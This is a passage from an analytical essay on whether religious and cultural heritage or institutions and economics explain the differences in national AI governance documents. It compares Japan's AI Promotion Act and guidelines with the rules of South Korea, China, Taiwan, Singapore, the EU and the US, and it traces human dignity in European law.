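Even if Shinto and Buddhism had little effect on the content of Japan's principles, culture might explain their legal form. Japan has an AI statute without penalties, along with guidelines that companies are legally free to ignore. Several writers attribute this to Japanese ideas about harmony or to a relaxed attitude toward machines. But why the government chose soft law and why companies follow it are separate questions. A cooperative culture could lead companies to follow guidelines that officials chose for purely economic reasons.

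### A statute without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and all of it was in force by 1 September. Most of its articles give tasks to the government, such as supporting research, sharing computing facilities and training experts. Businesses that develop or use AI have only one firm duty, set out in Article 7. In the government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), they "must cooperate" with national and local measures, whereas citizens only have to try to cooperate.

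Under Article 16, the government collects information about AI and analyses cases where misuse has harmed people's rights. It can then give guidance or advice to the companies involved, or take "other necessary measures". The Act sets no fine for ignoring the advice.

It is unclear what the "other necessary measures" could be. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, the government may publish the name of a company that violates its obligations. But the Act has no clause about naming companies, so this power would have to come from the general wording. The law firm briefing *Still no fines, still no mandates* (Clifford Chance, 2026) notes that the press reported a naming measure when the bill went to parliament. The government's December 2025 guidelines under the Act do not mention one.

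Those guidelines are voluntary, but they could matter in court. Clifford Chance expects that if an AI system causes harm, having followed them would help a company's directors show that they had done their duty. The guidelines also cover foreign companies that provide or use AI services in Japan.

Companies get more detailed advice from the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in April 2024. The guidelines have separate parts for businesses that develop AI, provide it to others or use it in their own work. Under the guidelines, each business should match its precautions to the likelihood and severity of harm. The ministries call them a "living document" and have revised them several times. The 2026 version takes account of the new Act and makes developers responsible for maintaining and adjusting their models after release.

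Officials call this approach "agile governance". As FPF's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* explains, the idea is that detailed rules made in advance soon become obsolete in a fast-moving field and may hold back innovation. Companies are therefore supposed to set goals, check how well their safeguards work and keep improving them, while the government does the same with its guidelines.

AI companies must also obey older, binding laws. Yoshinaga mentions that high-speed algorithmic traders have to register and manage their risks, and that large digital platforms have to be transparent and fair. But some of the amendments she lists loosened the law. Parliament changed the copyright and personal information acts to make it easier to train AI models, and the traffic act to allow some driverless cars.

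Japan also passes strict technology laws. A 2024 law on competition in smartphone software, aimed at Apple and Google, allows penalties of 20% of the relevant turnover. We would not expect such a law if Japan had a general cultural dislike of binding rules.

### Harmony and the absence of fear

Yoshinaga gives the more detailed account of why companies follow the guidelines. She again appeals to *wa*, or harmony, but most of her explanation is about incentives. Companies know that if they ignore a guideline, they may damage their reputation, lose government support or face stricter regulation later. Leading companies also sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, and so implicitly commit to following them.

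Most of Yoshinaga's account would make sense to a company in any country. She adds that foreign companies which ignore the guidelines also risk restrictions or closer oversight. If they comply for this reason, their compliance doesn't depend on Japanese culture. Her most cultural claim is that companies in Japan fear a bad reputation far more than legal penalties. This may be true, but she doesn't compare them with companies elsewhere, and legal penalties for misusing AI are rare in Japan, so companies there have little reason to fear them.

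The World Economic Forum similarly attributes Japan's approach to harmony, trust and long-term relationships in *Global leadership, local action*. Long-term relationships could be a cultural value, but one would also expect them between ministries and companies that have to deal with each other for decades.

Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, tries to explain the government's choice. His argument goes roughly like this:

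1. Religion and popular culture lead Western people to see robots as threats and Japanese people to see them as friends, much as Jecker and Nakazawa argue. Ichikawa adds that Christians regard building an intelligent being as blasphemous, because only God can create one.
2. As a result, the Japanese worry less that AI will one day match human abilities and threaten humanity's survival.
3. Without this fear, few people in Japan call for strict rules on AI before it has caused harm.

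The last step is the weakest, because fear for humanity's survival explains little of the European law that Ichikawa contrasts with Japan's approach. Most of the EU AI Act covers present uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers and identifying people by their faces. Ichikawa separates such "real social risks", which he thinks every society has to deal with, from fears about future AI. Japanese officials could have no fear that AI will threaten humanity and still want a binding law on its use in hiring.

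Ichikawa also measures the share of sentences about governance in each government's AI strategy. It is 65% for the EU, 26% for the United States, 24% for the United Kingdom and 2.5% for Japan. These figures are hard to compare because the documents have different purposes. The EU text is a white paper that prepared the way for regulation, while Japan's 2022 strategy was about getting people to use AI. Japan had put most of its thinking about governance in separate guidelines.

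He also gives reasons for soft law that are less cultural. He thinks that precautionary regulation is hard to enact in the Japanese legal system, and that rigid rules would hold back innovation, the main aim of Japanese AI policy. If these reasons are right, a government could choose soft law even if its citizens feared AI.

### Ministries and their companies

A rival explanation starts with *gyōsei shidō*, or administrative guidance, in which a ministry asks a company to do something without formally ordering it. Japanese ministries relied heavily on it during the decades of rapid postwar growth. Companies often complied because the ministry controlled something else they needed. In 1965, for example, the trade ministry asked steelmakers to cut production. When Sumitomo Metal refused, the ministry threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal, and the company eventually gave in.

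Since 1994 a statute on administrative procedure has required that compliance with guidance be voluntary and has forbidden officials to punish anyone for refusing. But a company that refuses will still need the same ministry's goodwill when it wants a subsidy or a say in the next law. Yoshinaga describes much the same pressures for AI. On this view, officials chose soft law for AI partly because they already had an easy way to get companies to follow it.

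The ministries also have other reasons to prefer soft law. Ichikawa describes a long tradition of industrial policy led by the economy ministry, which also wrote the 2022 guidelines on putting AI principles into practice. Officials whose main job is to help industry grow have a reason to avoid rules that companies would find expensive. Few officials outside the economy and communications ministries know much about AI, and enforcing a strict law would require many inspectors who understand the technology.

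Japan is also trying to catch up in AI. The OECD database entry *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilisation of AI-related Technology* (OECD, 2026) describes the Act as a response to delays in domestic AI development and to public concerns. In its *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, Japan's Cabinet Office says the country aims to become the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI. If the government thinks Japanese companies are adopting AI too slowly, it has an obvious reason not to threaten them with fines.

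The official reasons for soft law are practical as well. In the preface to the business guidelines, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry argue that AI can help with labour shortages, that laws take too long to keep up with technology, and that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. They don't mention harmony, religion or Japanese attitudes to machines. Unstated assumptions may have played a part, but the practical reasons seem enough to explain the preference for soft law.

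The ruling party also came close to choosing binding rules. In February 2024 its AI project team outlined a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government. According to Ichikawa, the team's members were less concerned about risks within Japan than about avoiding criticism for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble around the world. By early 2025 governments elsewhere had turned towards promoting AI, and the bill that the cabinet sent to parliament that February contained no new regulations or penalties. Japanese culture can't have changed much in a year, but the international mood had changed, so politicians who wanted to keep up with other countries had less reason to insist on binding duties.

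### Why Japanese people rarely sue

Legal scholars have had a similar argument about why Japanese people sue each other much less often than Americans do. In 1963 the legal sociologist Takeyoshi Kawashima attributed this mainly to culture. He argued that people in traditional communities saw a lawsuit as an attack on a relationship and preferred informal compromise. He expected this attitude to weaken as Japan modernised.

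The American legal scholar John Haley called the reluctant Japanese litigant a myth in a 1978 article. He pointed out that people in Japan sued more often in some periods before the Second World War than after it. If tradition kept people out of court, the opposite should be true. Haley blamed the courts, which had too few judges, took too long and offered weak remedies. The state also let only a few hundred people a year qualify as lawyers.

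J. Mark Ramseyer, another American legal scholar, thought people avoided trials because they could predict the results. Japanese judges decide damages without a jury and have published detailed standards for traffic accidents. Once both sides know roughly what a court would award, they can agree on that sum and save the cost of a trial. In 1989 Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato compared court awards with what the families of people killed in traffic accidents received. The families got about as much as they could have expected from a judge.

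This finding counts against Kawashima, because people who valued avoiding conflict for its own sake would presumably have accepted much less. It also poses a problem for Haley, because if suing were prohibitively slow and expensive, insurers could have offered the families far less than a court would award.

Later evidence supported Haley on other kinds of dispute. Lawsuits increased rapidly in the 1990s, and in a 2006 article Tom Ginsburg and Glenn Hoetker compared prefectures and attributed much of the increase to simpler court procedures and a growing number of lawyers. Kawashima's theory could also explain the increase, since he had predicted more lawsuits as Japan modernised, but it has much more trouble explaining the fall in lawsuits after the war, when Japan was modernising very quickly.

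These studies don't rule out an effect of culture. They made progress by examining what people did when courts and incentives changed, rather than whether low litigation suited a harmonious society. The same approach would help explain compliance with AI guidelines. If culture makes companies comply, small companies should comply about as readily as large ones, and companies should follow a ministry with no power over them as readily as one that awards their contracts.

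A little evidence comes from comparing companies of different sizes. Ichikawa reports that government guidelines often don't reach small and medium-sized businesses. Their owners are Japanese, like the managers of large companies, but they have less contact with ministries and no seats on commissions. This fits the institutional explanation better than the cultural one, though some small businesses may never have heard of the guidelines.

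### Guidance that means "obey"

Legal form can be a poor guide to how much pressure companies are under. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (August 2026) compared rules in places with no developer of the most advanced models, including Japan, South Korea, the EU and Brazil. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots, in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents.

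They coded each document by its formal legal status, whatever its practical effect, and coded the strength of each provision's language separately. A "must" in a voluntary guideline therefore counts as a requirement within soft law. Japan's five relevant documents, four pieces of soft law and a strategy, contained 25 provisions. The researchers did not count the AI Promotion Act, presumably because it covers AI in general and has no provisions specific to general-purpose models. The mapping therefore shows no hard law for Japan even though the country has an AI statute.

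One of the five documents is a 2026 guideline on how government bodies should buy and use generative AI. Its provisions read like orders, though it creates no duty that a court could enforce. A Japanese expert told the researchers in an interview that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of screening telecommunications suppliers for national security. The ministry issued guidance without naming the company it had in mind, and everyone understood which one it was.

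The remark comes from one anonymous person. Schwab and colleagues interviewed experts on only three jurisdictions, Canada, Chile and Japan, and asked experts on the others to check their findings in writing. An interviewee in Seoul or London might have said something similar about their own ministries. The researchers also admit that their coding alone could not have revealed this difference between form and practice.

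Even if the expert is right that companies obey, they might do so out of respect for authority or because the government is a large customer. The second reason seems more likely, because in the expert's account the pressure comes through bidding and procurement. Similar things happen in countries with very different traditions. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks its licence. In Chile, chatbots on shopping sites began to identify themselves as AI after a consumer agency recommended it.

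In Canada, by contrast, an expert told the researchers that the country's voluntary AI code has little weight because the major developers have not signed it. Soft law seems to work where the body that issues it has some leverage over the companies, as Japanese ministries often do.

The mapping also makes Japan's choice look less unusual. Only 22% of the provisions across all twenty jurisdictions are in binding law. Israel and Switzerland, like Japan, have no binding law of the kind the researchers looked for. If so many governments with different religions and histories rely on soft law, Japan's reliance on it may not need a specifically Japanese explanation.

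### South Korea and the United States

South Korea shares Japan's Confucian and Buddhist heritage, and its ministries have also long used administrative guidance. But its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, creates binding duties. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI or "high-impact" AI, meaning AI used in sensitive fields such as health care and hiring. Providers of high-impact AI must also manage its risks and arrange human oversight.

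Further safety duties apply to the most powerful models. According to Schwab and colleagues, these are models that developers trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations and that also meet criteria for how advanced they are and how severe their effects could be. A company can face a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, if it fails to notify users, appoint a required representative in Korea or obey an order to correct a violation.

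The table compares the two countries with the United States. The last row ranks them by public concern about AI in Pew's 2025 survey.

| | Japan | South Korea | United States (federal government) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach | AI Promotion Act and voluntary guidelines | AI Basic Act with binding duties | No comprehensive AI statute; voluntary risk framework |
| Fines under it | None | Up to 30 million won | None |
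| Public concern about AI | In between | Lowest | Highest |

If Ichikawa is right, countries with more anxious citizens should have stricter laws. But Korea, which has the least anxious public of the three countries, passed the strictest national law. This isn't a direct test of his theory, because Pew asked about AI in daily life rather than threats to humanity's survival. A defender of the theory could also point out that Korea has many Christians and no Shinto tradition. But if Korean Christians had made the country more afraid of AI, the survey should have shown that fear.

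Korea is also a problem for the institutional explanation, because it passed a binding law despite its habit of administrative guidance. One possible reason is that members of parliament introduce most bills in Korea, whereas ministries draft most of the laws passed in Japan. Ministries that can already steer companies informally have little reason to draft a strict statute. This would explain the difference between the countries, but it needs evidence from the drafting records of both laws.

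The difference is also smaller in practice than in law. A fine of $20,000 means little to a large technology company, and Korean officials planned at least a year of guidance before imposing any fines. This restraint fits the concern for industry that Korean ministries had expressed in their 2020 standards.

The United States government has no significant Confucian or Shinto heritage, yet it has often relied on voluntary measures. As of 15 August 2026, the country still had no comprehensive federal AI statute, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). NIST, the federal standards agency, maintains a risk management framework that companies can choose to use. Federal agencies also apply older laws to AI in their own fields, much as Japanese agencies do.

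This shows that a government can prefer soft law without Japan's heritage, but that heritage may still have influenced Japan's choice, since two governments can make the same choice for different reasons. American companies also have less reason than Japanese ones to treat a voluntary framework as an order, because NIST doesn't regulate them.

American policy has changed much faster than any tradition could. In 2023 President Biden ordered federal agencies to act on AI safety and civil rights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and asked for a plan to remove barriers to AI development. As Prabhakar and colleagues note, the states have written many of the binding rules. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers of advanced models to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Californians and federal officials share a national heritage, so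 their policies probably differ more because of which party is in power.

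## Countries that share a heritage but not a system of government

Californians and federal officials share a heritage and still make different AI policies. Comparing whole countries is a more demanding test of whether a shared heritage leads to similar policies. If a tradition drives AI governance documents, places that share it should have similar ones even under different political systems. The documents should instead divide along political lines if the political system matters more.

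China, Taiwan and Singapore suit this test fairly well. Most people in all three have Chinese ancestors, including about three-quarters of Singapore's residents, and Confucian ideas have a long history in their families and schools. Their governments differ greatly. The Communist Party has ruled China since 1949. Taiwan's voters have elected their president directly since 1996. Singapore holds regular elections, but the same party has governed since 1959.

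A feature that these countries' documents share is evidence of the tradition's influence only if European and OECD texts lack it. The most obvious evidence would be Confucian vocabulary, such as the names of virtues or family duties. Close similarity to the OECD AI Principles would suggest borrowing instead. A country's political system is likely to matter most in its controls on what AI systems may say to the public.

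### China's binding rules

In July 2023, seven Chinese government bodies issued binding rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. AGORA's English text of these rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), names no religious or philosophical tradition. The first duty in Article 4 is to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The article then bans content including incitement to overturn the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information.

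The rest of Article 4 resembles OECD guidance on AI. Companies must prevent discrimination, respect privacy and intellectual property, and make their services more transparent and reliable.

To enforce the content rules, the regulators require a company that finds illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. But companies and universities that develop generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt, which suggests that the regulators worried most about what the public would read.

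The core socialist values are a list of twelve that the Party adopted in 2012:

- **For the nation:** prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony.
- **For society:** freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law.
- **For the individual:** patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness.

This list and the OECD's principles both mention democracy and the rule of law, but the Chinese Communist Party means a democracy under its own leadership, and it does not accept courts that could overrule it. Counting keywords could therefore make China's rules look closer to the OECD's than they are.

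Chinese officials have explained what violates core socialist values more precisely than what fulfils them. A technical standard from February 2024, which companies use in their security assessments, has a category for such violations. The entries in this category largely repeat the content banned in Article 4, and a developer could meet the standard without knowing anything about Confucianism.

China also banned much of this content before the twelve values existed. In 2000, its State Council banned subversion, separatism, ethnic hatred and obscenity online. It also banned "feudal superstition", a Communist term for much of traditional folk religion, so these controls can hardly have started as a defence of tradition.

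### How the Party came to claim the tradition

In 1973 and 1974 the Chinese Communist Party ran a national campaign against Confucius as a defender of slave owners. But in February 2014 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the core socialist values must be based on "fine traditional Chinese culture". He named benevolence, concern for the people, integrity, justice and harmony among its teachings. In 2021 he called on the Party to combine Marxism with traditional culture as well as with China's present conditions.

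This makes the Party's influence hard to separate from the tradition's. A regulator that requires a chatbot to promote integrity may be following the Party's list, but the Party now attributes that list partly to the tradition, so both could explain the requirement.

One way to separate the influence of tradition from that of government is to look at which parts of the tradition the Party leaves out. The word "fine" lets officials decide which parts of the culture count. Confucius's advice to tell a prince the truth even if it offends him, which Sen quoted against Lee Kuan Yew, is as traditional as harmony. A chatbot that followed this advice when discussing Chinese leaders would probably break the 2023 rules. If tradition determined the rules, one would expect them to keep at least some of the parts that are inconvenient for the Party.

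Governments with other traditions make similar claims. In November 2023 President Vladimir Putin of Russia, where the main religious tradition is Orthodox Christianity, complained that Western generative models ignore or "cancel" Russian culture, and called for Russian alternatives. The wish for AI that reflects the national heritage therefore seems to have more to do with nationalism than with the content of any one heritage.

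### Companions and traditional culture

The clearest reference to tradition in China's AI rules came in a December 2025 draft on "human-like" AI, such as chatbots that act as friends or partners. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* quotes a requirement that training data be "consistent with socialist core values and reflect excellent traditional Chinese culture". It was unclear how a company could comply, because deciding how many classical poems or Confucian texts are enough is much harder than removing banned phrases from a dataset.

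Five government bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) mentions socialist core values but not traditional culture in its summary of the training data article. The summary may be incomplete, so this is only weak evidence that the regulators dropped the phrase. If they did, they presumably thought the rules needed the Party's values but not the tradition.

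The content of these rules may be more Confucian than their wording. Companies must not damage users' real relationships or offer minors a virtual parent or partner. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* reports that the draft would also have stopped companies from simulating elderly users' relatives. A Confucian could easily approve, since a son who leaves a chatbot to comfort his mother neglects a duty only he can perform.

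Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, found a similar contrast between the draft and laws in New York and California. In Xin's account, American legislators treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide how intimate to be with it, and intervene mainly in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese regulators want developers to build values into the AI, and see the user as a vulnerable person with family and social ties.

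New York and China impose many of the same practical duties on companion chatbots. New York requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine, while China requires reminders about time spent after every two hours of continuous use. Both also require a response when a user seems suicidal. Italy's data protection authority went further in February 2023, when it ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Concern about artificial friends is not, then, specific to Confucian countries. China also had a recent precedent of its own, a 2021 rule limiting children to three hours of online games a week.

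Singer and Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, see the draft as a move beyond content control towards wider social risks. They are right, but the final rules keep the content controls. They repeat the bans on subversion and separatism and add "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. China also introduced ethics reviews for AI in spring 2026. According to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the 2025 draft of that regulation required committees to check that a technology does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The second check protects a political system, regardless of its people's traditions.

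### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

Taiwan's government once championed Confucius while the Chinese Communist Party attacked him. In 1966, as the Cultural Revolution began on the mainland, President Chiang Kai-shek's government launched a movement to revive Chinese culture and promoted Confucian ethics in schools. If AI documents reflected heritage directly, Taiwan's would be a good place to look for Confucian language.

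Taiwan's AI Basic Act, in force since 14 January 2026, contains no Confucian terms. Article 4 gives the government seven principles to follow:

1. Sustainable development and well-being
2. Human autonomy
3. Privacy protection and data governance
4. Cybersecurity and safety
5. Transparency and explainability
6. Fairness and non-discrimination
7. Accountability

Each of Taiwan's headings matches one of the seven requirements in the EU Ethics Guidelines. Under the coding rule used earlier for five official lists, Taiwan's headings overlap 100% with the EU's, 86% with the OECD's and only 40% with China's. Taiwan's principle of human autonomy also includes respect for "the rule of law and democratic values", which is very close to the OECD's wording.

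The drafting history also suggests borrowing. The explanatory note to a 2023 draft published in a Taiwanese law journal cites policies from the United States, the EU, Germany, Japan, South Korea and China. Wang Chi-Hsuan, a Taiwanese legal scholar, compared an official draft with one from a private foundation and found that the ethical principles in both differed little from those of other major countries. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the final definition of AI closely follows the EU AI Act. *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes expert meetings, consultations with industry and public hearings, but mentions no philosophical source.

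The cultural values in Taiwan's Act seem to include more than Confucianism. Article 1 lists safeguarding "national cultural values" among the Act's aims, which a defender of the cultural view could cite. But Article 13 calls for training data and results that show the country's multicultural values, and Taiwan's constitution already commits the state to cultural pluralism and to preserving Indigenous languages.

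The legislators may also have intended the cultural clause partly to protect Taiwan from China, with which it shares a heritage. In October 2023 Taiwan's national academy withdrew an experimental language model after users found that it answered from a mainland point of view, such as by naming China's national day instead of Taiwan's. The two places share a written language, so Taiwanese developers can easily import mainland assumptions along with their data.

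The Act imposes no obligations on the private sector, according to Li and Hsiung in *AI Watch*. Article 5 requires the government to prevent uses of AI that break other laws, including laws on misinformation, social order and national security. This wording sounds a little like China's, but the Act does not list forbidden political opinions or require companies to submit chatbots for a security assessment.

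### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government has also promoted Confucianism. In the 1980s it brought in foreign scholars to help design a secondary-school course on Confucian ethics. In 1991 parliament adopted five "Shared Values", which began with "nation before community and society above self" and ended with racial and religious harmony. Officials who wanted to give AI an Asian ethic therefore already had suitable language to use.

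In its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the second edition of a voluntary guide from 2019, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) declined to set out new ethical principles because so many others had already published their own. It acknowledged "a penumbra of variation across cultures" but did not describe any local variation. It asked only that companies make their AI decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and keep their AI systems human-centric. Most of the guide is practical advice, such as when a person should approve an AI system's decision.

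An annex to the guide collects twelve principles, which the commission compiled from texts by the OECD, the European Commission, IEEE and two other technology groups, along with comments from industry. One line encourages data practices that promote "virtues that contribute to human flourishing". Virtue and flourishing are also the central ideas of Aristotle's ethics, so the line need not have a Confucian source. The guide's acknowledgements list 38 organisations, mostly companies such as Apple, Google, Grab and DBS.

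Later versions are more technical. AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) covers nine areas, including incident reporting, security and third-party testing. It addresses misleading content through watermarks and other ways of showing where content came from. It also suggests that governments help build datasets that reflect a country's "cultural and social diversity", again treating culture as plural. In January 2026 Singapore added a guide to AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the guide's advice as limiting agents' powers, keeping humans accountable, adding technical controls and informing users. Officials launched the guide in Davos, as they had both editions of the original framework, so they evidently wanted foreign business leaders to notice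 it.

Singapore's government controls content through laws rather than through these frameworks. Under a 2019 law, ministers can order people and websites to correct or remove statements that the ministers consider false. A 2024 law bans realistic AI-generated videos of candidates during elections. Both laws apply to AI-generated content, so the government had no need to put political controls in a guide for business.

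*The Flavours of Ethical AI in Asia*, by the consultants Rajaratnam and Lu, makes the opposite case, that Asian governments' AI principles are "truly emblematic" of each country's cultural, economic and political identity. But its examples are nearly all economic or political. It calls Singapore's framework pragmatic and market-oriented, links Japan's principles to its ageing population and labour shortages, and attributes China's to its authoritarian system.

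| | China | Taiwan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian vocabulary | None in 2023, apart from "harmony" among the twelve values; "traditional Chinese culture" in the 2025 draft | None; "national" and "multicultural" values | None |
| Closeness to the OECD principles | Partial, and second to the Party's values | Very close | Close, mostly through citation |
| Control of content | Extensive, within the AI rules | Left to other laws | Left to other laws, some of them strict |
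| Duties for companies | Binding | None in the Act | Voluntary |

Nothing in the table is shared by all three places but absent from Western documents. The texts differ most on content, where the political explanation predicts a difference. Singapore fits that explanation less well, because its government controls public speech more than Taiwan's does but issued the mildest AI documents of the three.

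### Size, trade and mixed traditions

Trade could explain why Taiwan's and Singapore's AI documents follow international texts so closely. Taiwan depends on exporting chips and electronics, and Singapore depends on being a convenient base for foreign companies. Article 16 of the Taiwanese Act directs the digital ministry to consult international standards and build a risk framework compatible with them. Taiwan also has a diplomatic reason to use similar language to other democracies, because most of them don't formally recognise it.

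Small states also have little power over AI developers. Schwab and colleagues write that governments without a leading developer must govern "models built elsewhere" by companies they cannot license or tax. A Singaporean official who wanted every chatbot to teach filial piety would have trouble persuading an American company to retrain its model. China has its own developers and a huge market, so its officials can insist on local values. The contrast between China and the other two may therefore be partly due to size as well as one-party rule.

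Hong Kong also has a mostly Chinese population and has been under Beijing's sovereignty since 1997, but its government issued a voluntary guideline on generative AI in 2025. Like Singapore, it is a small financial centre that wants foreign business. This is weak evidence that economic position affects the legal form of AI rules even under the same national leadership. Beijing also lets Hong Kong keep a separate legal system, which could explain the difference instead.

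Three or four cases are too few to hold all these factors constant, so the comparison is better for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. A shared Chinese heritage is clearly not enough to produce similar AI documents, just as Japan's and South Korea's overlapping traditions did not lead them to the same kind of law. But a Confucian influence could still exist in Taiwan or Singapore and be outweighed by trade.

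The heritage also varies among the three places. About a quarter of Singapore's residents are Malay, Indian or from other groups, and many Chinese Singaporeans are Christians. In Taiwan, Buddhism, Daoism and folk religion are probably more visible in daily life than Confucian texts are. People on the mainland grew up with decades of campaigns against all of these traditions. Given this variety, a Confucian feature common to all three documents would have been stronger evidence of the tradition's influence. Since they don't share one, someone who thinks tradition shapes these documents can argue that the places never had enough of it in common for a fair test.

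### The European Union and the United States

Europeans and Americans share Christianity and the Enlightenment, and both live in democracies. Neither this broad heritage nor this broad type of government would lead us to expect the large differences between their AI policies.

But the policies are very different. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets binding rules for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the voluntary code that model developers can follow to demonstrate compliance. Developers who sign it must identify large-scale risks, decide whether these are acceptable, and keep a model off the market if they are not.

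The United States has no comparable federal statute. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats AI mainly as a race to win and calls for removing regulations that slow its development. Federal agencies can influence AI companies through voluntary standards, government purchasing and export controls.

Finer differences within the shared heritage probably explain some of the gap between American and European policy. Americans inherited a strong suspicion of government from their revolution, while Europeans have Catholic social teaching, social democracy and the memory of totalitarianism. But the EU applies the same Act to mostly Catholic Poland, historically Lutheran Denmark and Orthodox Greece, and American policy changed sharply between two presidents within a few years. Dividing the heritage more finely also makes it easier to find a tradition that matches any policy after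 the fact.

Interests and institutions explain more than heritage does. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so strict rules would cost the United States more than Europe, where they would mostly protect people from foreign companies. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in the 1990s that the EU relies on regulation because its budget is small and companies pay most of the cost of complying with rules. European policy also responds to economic pressure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems after companies complained that they were not ready.

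Du calls the EU's approach rights-based, the American one market-driven and the Chinese one state-centric. These labels describe political economies more than religions or philosophies. They also obscure the fact that the American and Chinese governments have both tried to influence the values that chatbots express. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and cited diversity and inclusion policies as an example of the bias he wanted to exclude. An American company that ignores the order may lose government contracts, but it can still sell the same model to everyone else. In China, a company whose model breaks the content rules can lose the right to offer it to the public.

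## Documents in which a tradition can be traced

Comparing countries can rule out explanations, but it rarely shows a tradition entering a text. For a few AI governance documents, we can trace much of how this happened, and these cases are a useful standard for judging weaker claims. They differ in how the tradition entered the document and in whether it changed any rule.

### Human dignity in Europe

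The European High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence put human dignity first among the rights behind its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). It took dignity from the law, explaining that it had started from the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter, proclaimed in 2000, opens by declaring human dignity inviolable, as does the West German constitution of 1949, the Basic Law. Roman Herzog, who chaired the convention that drafted the Charter, had been president of Germany and of its constitutional court.

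The experts moved closer to German law as they revised their text. In December 2018 they wrote that dignity means respecting people as individuals, "rather than merely as data subjects". The public then sent in more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final version describes people as moral subjects, not "merely" as objects to be "sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". German judges use a similar test, under which the state violates dignity if it treats a person as a mere object. Günter Dürig, a Catholic legal scholar, proposed this test in the 1950s and took much of it from Kant.

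It is harder to say which tradition put dignity into the constitutions. On the usual account, lawmakers horrified by the Holocaust turned to Kant. Moyn (2014), in *The secret history of constitutional dignity*, argues that they got the idea mainly from Catholic politics:

1. The American and French revolutionaries declared rights without relying on dignity.
2. The first country to make dignity a founding principle was Ireland in 1937. The preamble to its constitution begins in the name of the Holy Trinity and aims to assure "the dignity and freedom of the individual".
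3. The West Germans who wrote the Basic Law were not yet preoccupied with the murder of the Jews, and there were no Kantians among them.
4. Dignity therefore entered constitutional law through Christians who wanted an alternative to secular liberalism.

Ireland is a less purely Catholic example than this suggests. Coffey finds in *Constitutional Drafting and Contemporary Debates* that the drafters of its constitution also used Commonwealth and liberal democratic ideas. Germany's 1919 constitution had already promised everyone an existence worthy of a human being, which was a socialist demand as well as a Christian one. But that constitution did not make dignity the basis of all other rights.

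Other critics think Moyn is right about Christian influence but exaggerates it. One, writing for The Immanent Frame, an online forum on religion, notes that the people who drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1947 and 1948 included two Catholics, but also the Jewish jurist René Cassin, the Confucian scholar Peng Chun Chang, and John Humphrey, a Canadian with little connection to any church. Kirchhoffer (2016) argues that the drafters deliberately made dignity secular, and that this is why so many people could accept it.

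Chang is an especially good example of a named drafter who carried a tradition into a text. An early draft of Article 1 described human beings as endowed with reason. Chang wanted to add the Confucian idea of *ren*, which he explained in English as "two-man-mindedness", or awareness of other people. His colleagues added the word "conscience". A reader who saw only the published article would probably guess the word came from Christianity.

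Part of the dispute about Moyn is moral rather than historical. Bok, in *Did the Christians Ruin Rights?*, admires Moyn's historical work but considers his later book on the subject essentially a polemic. *The Last Christian Settlement* (2020) accepts that Christians blended dignity with human rights after the war, but argues that rights spoiled dignity, not the reverse. Johnston-White, in *A Moral Language for Our Time?*, adds that later readers, including other Christians, made something different of rights from what conservative Christians had first wanted.

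Theodor Heuss, a liberal who helped to write the Basic Law, called dignity an "uninterpreted thesis", which one person could understand theologically, another philosophically and a third ethically. His remark may be the best evidence about the Basic Law, and I think it counts against crediting a single tradition. Christians and Kantians could both vote for the sentence on dignity, and the drafters chose not to decide between them.

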